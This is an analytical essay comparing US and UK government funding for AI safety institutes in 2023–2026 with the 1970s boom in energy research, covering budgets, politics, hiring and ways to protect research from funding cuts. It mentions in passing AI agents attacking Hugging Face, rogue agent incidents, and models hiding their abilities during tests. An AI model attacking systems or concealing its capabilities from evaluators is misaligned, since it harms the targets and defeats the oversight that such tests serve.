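US government funding for AI safety research has not yet surged. The government's main office for testing advanced AI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), received $10 million in fiscal 2026, as it did in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Even without adjusting for inflation since 2005, that is less than half a percent of federal spending on energy research in 1974, when the energy boom was just starting. Britain spends more on its equivalent office and promised it a large increase in October 2026.

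The energy record is therefore mainly a warning about what could happen if alarm about AI does lead to a boom.

### Budgets and alarms since 2023

Britain and the United States both founded AI safety institutes in 2023, when AI risks were intensely debated, including at an international summit at Bletchley Park in England. Both governments removed "safety" from the institutes' names in 2025. Britain's became the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February, with more emphasis on national security and crime, according to ADS's *UK AI Security Institute established* (2025). Peter Kyle, the minister responsible, said its work "won't change" (TechRadar's *UK renames AI Security Institute, drops "safety" in pivot to cybersecurity*). The American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June. MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*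 reports that officials wanted the name to reflect a focus on innovation and standards.

The new names did not lead to large cuts. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reports that the British government set aside £240 million for AISI in June 2025. DSIT, the department that runs the institute, planned to spend £66 million on it in 2025/26 and then £60 million a year through 2029/30, enough to "maintain current operations" (DSIT, 2025). With inflation of 2 percent a year, the 2029/30 budget would buy about 16 percent less than the 2025/26 budget. The department's total research budget was due to grow faster than inflation, so AISI's funding was stable but not a priority.

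The instructions accompanying the 2026 appropriation, which Federal Budget IQ quotes, allow "up to" $10 million for CAISI out of at least $55 million for AI work at its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

The first large increase proposed for CAISI came before the alarming incidents of summer 2026. In their June presentation, *NIST Budget Update*, Gates and Szakal (2026) reported that the Trump administration had requested $28 million for CAISI in fiscal 2027, up from what they listed as $11 million. The stated reasons included testing AI for cybersecurity, chemical and biological threats, but also American dominance over foreign competitors. The request would also cut funding for NIST's laboratories by 14 percent.

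In April, *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026) urged appropriators to fund NIST's AI work fully. In June, the House science committee approved a bill to make CAISI permanent and authorize $20 million a year, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill's sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, proposed raising the amount to $100 million but withdrew the amendment because nobody knew how much CAISI would need.

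In July, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, had attacked the software company Hugging Face. The next day, Obernolte told a hearing that CAISI would eventually need closer to $100 million a year. By November, a bill he had co-written included that amount for each year from 2027 to 2029, according to Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026). The incident may have helped the $100 million figure gain support, but Obernolte had suggested it a month earlier.

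None of this was an appropriation. Congress had passed no regular spending bills when fiscal 2027 began on October 1, as The Vanguard USA's *Senate MilCon Bill Funds Full $28.6B Construction Request* (2026) notes. The government was still running on a stopgap measure at the end of November. The Senate Appropriations Committee's summary of its proposed bill, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, lists $1.1 billion for NIST but does not mention CAISI.

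Britain is the clearest example of funding rising after alarm about AI. On October 24, 2026, the government announced another £120 million for AISI. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* connects the announcement to the incidents involving OpenAI and Anthropic models. Two days before the announcement, governments and companies around the world had shut down websites after AI models found critical flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language. The budget also included £40 million for a unit to investigate and respond to rogue agent incidents, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026).

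If the government spreads the £120 million over three years, AISI will have about £100 million a year instead of £60 million.

| Date | Event | Public money for the two offices |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | AI risk debate and Bletchley summit | Both offices founded; $10 million for the American one in fiscal 2024 |
| 2025 | Both drop "safety" from their names | American budget unchanged; Britain plans £60 million a year after £66 million |
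| First half of 2026 | No major public incident yet | Administration requests $28 million for CAISI |
| July 2026 | OpenAI discloses the Hugging Face attack | Support in Congress for $100 million a year, but no new appropriation by the end of November |
| October 2026 | Flaws in PHP, after a summer of incidents | Britain promises AISI another £120 million |

These figures do not show that AI safety budgets generally follow alarm. The 2023 debate helped create the offices, but the American budget then stayed the same for three years. The largest presidential request came before the summer's incidents, which had not yet led to any American funding. Britain's increase fits the pattern, but a single increase is weak evidence, and the British government also had other motives. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) argues that better protection will give investors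 confidence and encourage people to use AI.

### New money, promises and reassigned staff

Britain's announcement is larger than the increase for AISI because it also covers other work. techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026) lists more than £415 million for AI security, including £165 million for protection against biological threats and £130 million for a cyber defense program and a center that looks for weaknesses in the country's systems. AISI's share is about 29 percent. techUK, a trade association that had lobbied for the AISI increase, describes the AI security funding as new money. OpenAI and Anthropic are also contributing up to £200 million in model access and usage credits, which the biosecurity program can't use to pay salaries.

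Several American responses would not pay for safety research. *After water attacks, Capitol Hill offers its own proposal* (Starks, 2026) describes a bill for a $100 million pilot program to give operators of critical infrastructure free access to advanced AI. The program could help a water company defend itself, but it would do little to make the AI controllable. President Trump's response in October was a task force with 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*.

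AI companies do their own safety research but don't generally publish a separate budget for it. Private foundations also fund safety research, but their grants often cover several years, so a large grant may not mean a large yearly budget. We therefore can't match private spending to the alarms as we can the two governments' spending.

Companies can also respond by reassigning staff, without spending more. In an August 2026 post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic said it had moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. At an assumed cost of $400,000 each per year, their time is worth about $60 million a year, more than twice the request for CAISI. But much of the work may not be safety research, and Anthropic could move the engineers back at any time.

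### What triggers funding and what could end it

None of these sources on AI budgets compares them with energy research, so the parallels from here on are inferences from the two records.

In the 1970s, anyone could see the price of oil, and drivers paid it every week, whereas AI risk has no price. The public learns about AI risk from occasional incidents, often only if a company discloses them. Officials could therefore underestimate a growing danger for years and then react suddenly to one frightening disclosure.

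Congress has a reason to react. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes an exit poll from that month's elections in which more than half of voters said AI and data centers had weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. Democrats will control both houses from January 2027, and more than two dozen House members from both parties have joined a new AI safety caucus. These are promising conditions for the "bidding up" that Breetz found in energy policy, where politicians competed to propose larger programs.

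But the poll question combined AI with data centers, so some of those voters may have been thinking about electricity bills or local construction. Like drivers in the gasoline lines of 1974, worried voters may care little about research and prefer regulation or job protection to more money for CAISI.

Without a price, it is harder to know when to cut a program. When oil got cheaper, synthetic fuels became less valuable, so there was a reasonable case for spending less on them. A year without AI incidents wouldn't show that AI had become safe, because companies would presumably still be building more capable systems. It might mean that nobody had noticed or disclosed a problem. Politicians could still treat a quiet year as a reason to cut safety budgets, as if it were a fall in the price of oil.

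It would be equally hard to show that an AI safety research program had outlived its purpose. Critics of the Clinch River reactor had strong evidence against it in uranium prices and electricity demand, and Congress still took years to stop funding it. A poor AI safety program might last longer because its managers could always say the danger was still ahead.

A change of government could end a funding boom before the public loses interest. Reagan's election ended the boom in applied energy research while oil was near its highest price. The 2025 changes to the AI institutes were much milder, and the new Congress may want to spend more, so political turnover can also increase funding.

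A government can also weaken a research office without cutting its budget. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the White House removed CAISI's new director in April 2026, four days after he started, partly because the White House was hostile to Anthropic, his former employer. In June the administration stopped the office from publishing its assessments of AI models. Judged by its budget request alone, CAISI would have seemed to be doing well.

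### How quickly the field can use more money

Federal energy research funding took six years to triple. CAISI's budget would grow about two and a half times in one year under the administration's request, and about ninefold if Congress appropriated $100 million. As with renewable energy in the 1970s, these multiples are large partly because the starting budget is so low. An extra $90 million is a small sum for the AI industry, but one office could have difficulty spending it well.

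Hiring is the main obstacle. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told Congress in July that people who can test AI models could easily earn more at private companies. He wanted CAISI to attract them for temporary "tours of duty". Higher pay might help, but some recruits would be leaving safety work at those companies, so the total amount of safety research might hardly change.

Energy research could draw engineers from related industries, and AI safety can probably recruit some of its staff the same way. Anthropic's reassignment shows that a company can shift 150 engineers quickly when the problem is close to their existing work, though not that those engineers could design a good test for whether a model is hiding its abilities.

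Despite this shortage, an office can spend some of the money on computing time, which it can increase much faster than its staff. But more computing is useful only if somebody knows which experiments to run.

A government office can grow well beyond CAISI's size, as AISI has. Transformer says AISI has more than three times CAISI's staff and almost six times its funding. The funding ratio seems to treat AISI's £60 million as if it were $60 million when comparing it with CAISI's $10 million, so the real gap is probably wider. In 2026, AI companies' reports on their newest models listed several weaknesses that AISI had found, but none that CAISI had found. This suggests that the larger budget was useful, although AISI also had better political connections.

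### Who will use the results

Synthetic fuels had no customers once oil was cheaper. AI safety research doesn't face the same kind of competition. When AISI finds a way around a model's safeguards, the developer can fix the weakness before release, regardless of market prices. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory's tests of solar modules were useful in a similar way.

Companies can ignore the results. According to Transformer, neither AI companies nor the rest of the federal government has any legal duty to listen to CAISI. Solar manufacturers wanted longer-lasting modules because customers would pay for them, but an AI company may be less eager to adopt a safety measure that delays its product, particularly if most of the benefit goes to people who aren't its customers.

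Regulation could change this, as efficiency standards did for refrigerators. Lau and colleagues report that Representative Lori Trahan was revising a bill to expand reporting of AI safety incidents and to require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. Auditors would need reliable tests, so a law like this could make publicly funded research much more useful.

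A law could also require something that researchers don't yet know how to do, as the 2007 biofuels mandate did. An AI law that required proof of safety before researchers had a good test for it might produce only paperwork.

### How long the results may take

The refrigerator compressor project produced results in about three years, but the work on shale gas and lithium batteries took two decades or more to produce a large commercial success. Whether AI safety research has that much time depends on when very capable AI arrives, and forecasts of that date vary widely.

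The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports relatively late forecasts of artificial general intelligence. It sets a demanding definition, requiring AI to do better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens before 2100, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent record of predictions) in 2047.

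Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026), which is on the early side of the debate, estimated that the length of the tasks AI can complete, measured by how long they take a skilled person, was doubling every 4 to 4.5 months. After two more years at that rate, a system that can now complete a 16-hour task would be able to complete one that takes a person four to six months of full-time work. The trend could slow, and completing long tasks is not the same as having general intelligence, so the two forecasts aren't directly comparable.

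If the early forecasters are right, research that starts in 2027 and pays off in 2047 will be much too late for the systems that worry them most. It could also be too late under the later forecasts, because a median of 2047 means there is about an even chance that the technology arrives before then.

The energy successes that matter most for a short deadline are therefore the quick, modest ones, such as testing a product, finding out why it fails, and proving to regulators that a better version is possible. Finding weaknesses in AI models before release is similar work. But developing a method for reliably controlling AI that is more capable than its developers might take as long as developing the lithium battery did.

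AI safety research may move faster than energy research because it doesn't require building plants or drilling wells. But the technology it studies also changes faster, so a test designed for one AI model may be useless for the next. A solar module from 1985 could still be on a roof twenty years later.

### The case for a boom even if it ends badly

The energy record seems to favor steady funding. The best counterargument is that steady funding only makes sense when there is plenty of time. If dangerous AI could arrive in four years, a government should spend heavily now, even if voters later lose interest and the budget collapses, because money saved for year eight would be useless after a severe enough disaster in year four.

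The earlier hypothetical comparison of a steady budget (10 units a year) with an early boom (20 units a year for four years, then 3.33) shows how strong this argument is. The figures here are again based on the assumptions that results grow with the square root of spending and that 10 percent of knowledge is lost each year.

After four years, the stock of knowledge is 15.4 units under the boom and 10.9 under the steady plan. After ten years, the steady plan is ahead, with 20.6 units to 16.7. If the government needs the knowledge in either year four or year ten, and a unit is equally valuable in both, the boom gives it 4.5 more units at the early deadline and 3.9 fewer at the late one. The boom is then the better choice if the chance of the early deadline is above about 46 percent.

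But this assumes that the government can double its spending without waste. If rushed hiring and hasty projects reduce the boom's output by a quarter, its advantage in year four shrinks to 0.7 units and its disadvantage in year ten grows to 5.9. The boom is then the better choice only if the chance of an early deadline is above 90 percent.

| Assumption | Boom's advantage in year 4 | Boom's disadvantage in year 10 | Chance of an early deadline needed to prefer the boom |
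|---|---|---|---|
| No waste from rapid growth | 4.5 | 3.9 | 46% |
| A quarter of the boom's output wasted | 0.7 | 5.9 | 90% |

So people who agree about when dangerous AI will arrive could still reasonably disagree about a funding boom if they have different views on how fast the field can grow. The example also treats an early failure as no worse than a late one. Someone who thinks the first very capable systems will decide everything that follows should give year four much more weight, which would lower both percentages.

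There is also an argument for saving some of the money, because AI may become good at safety research, and the same spending could then achieve far more in year eight than it would today. Energy research had no equivalent, since the technologies it produced, such as better solar cells, could not do further research. But the plan would depend on being able to trust the AI that did the research, and researchers would first have to work out how to do that.

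The reply to the warning is strongest when the alternative to a boom is a low budget throughout, as may have been true of energy in the 1970s. A low budget throughout may also be the more realistic comparison for American AI safety research, because CAISI's budget didn't grow between fiscal 2024 and 2026.

### Ways to protect research from a bust

A multi-year commitment helps protect a laboratory from cuts, especially once the government has signed a grant and is legally bound to pay it. AISI has a commitment through 2029/30, which is much better than CAISI's yearly appropriation, but DSIT describes its figures as a guide and can move money away from work that disappoints it. American energy programs fared worse in 2025, when Congress took back uncommitted money from the 2022 law.

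Japan's ten-year subsidy for rooftop solar panels is the best evidence that long commitments work. But the money went to customers, so it may be weak evidence about research grants.

Making CAISI permanent would do more to protect the office than its budget, because Congress could authorize $100 million a year and still appropriate $10 million. Obernolte argues that it is unhealthy for each new administration to create another agency, and the short life of ERDA supports his argument.

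The energy record offers less support for reserves. The Synthetic Fuels Corporation's unspent billions were easy for Congress to take back. A reserve held by a foundation or university ought to be safer because Congress can't take it back, but none of the energy histories provides a direct test. The closest example is the Gas Research Institute, whose surcharge on gas sales let its budget grow through the 1980s without yearly appropriations.

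The evidence is better for small projects that grow only after they succeed, as Danish wind turbines did. The three cheap American building projects and Myers and Lanahan's study of grants to small companies also suggest that modest sums can achieve a lot.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) already makes small grants. Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research* describes a £5 million program with up to £200,000 for each project, enough for at least 25 projects if the fund spends all its money. AISI puts its total grant funding at more than £15 million. It is too early to say how well these grants work.

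Small projects have less political protection, as when breeder studies lost money to Clinch River. A safety program made up of many small grants would waste less on any single mistake but would have fewer powerful defenders. Funding each project in full at the start would help, because a two-year grant could then continue through a bad budget year.

Having several funders also protected some energy research, such as the work on coal-bed methane and lithium batteries. Having several funders protects research only if they have different reasons to stop funding it, and in the 1980s American companies and the government cut energy research at the same time.

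AI safety funders may be less independent of one another than they look. If AI companies lost money, they might cut their own safety teams and their contributions to public institutes at about the same time. Foundations whose wealth is in technology shares could also have less to give. But Britain and the United States have followed different paths so far, so a researcher who loses American funding might find work in London. AISI would be wise not to let company credits replace its own budget, because it tests those companies' products.

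Preserving data and tools is probably the cheapest protection against funding cuts. Published work on batteries and shale survived the cuts surprisingly well. AI safety researchers could publish their software, experimental records and failed attempts. Some tests would have to stay private, because developers could train models to pass them and attackers could learn from the weaknesses they reveal. Another government office could keep copies of those tests.

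The order that stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments is more worrying than a small budget cut, because other researchers will have little to build on if the office later loses its staff. Even publication can't preserve everything, as Mitchell Energy found with slick water fracturing. A program that expects a bust should therefore keep at least a few experienced people through the lean years, even if that means starting fewer projects during the boom.
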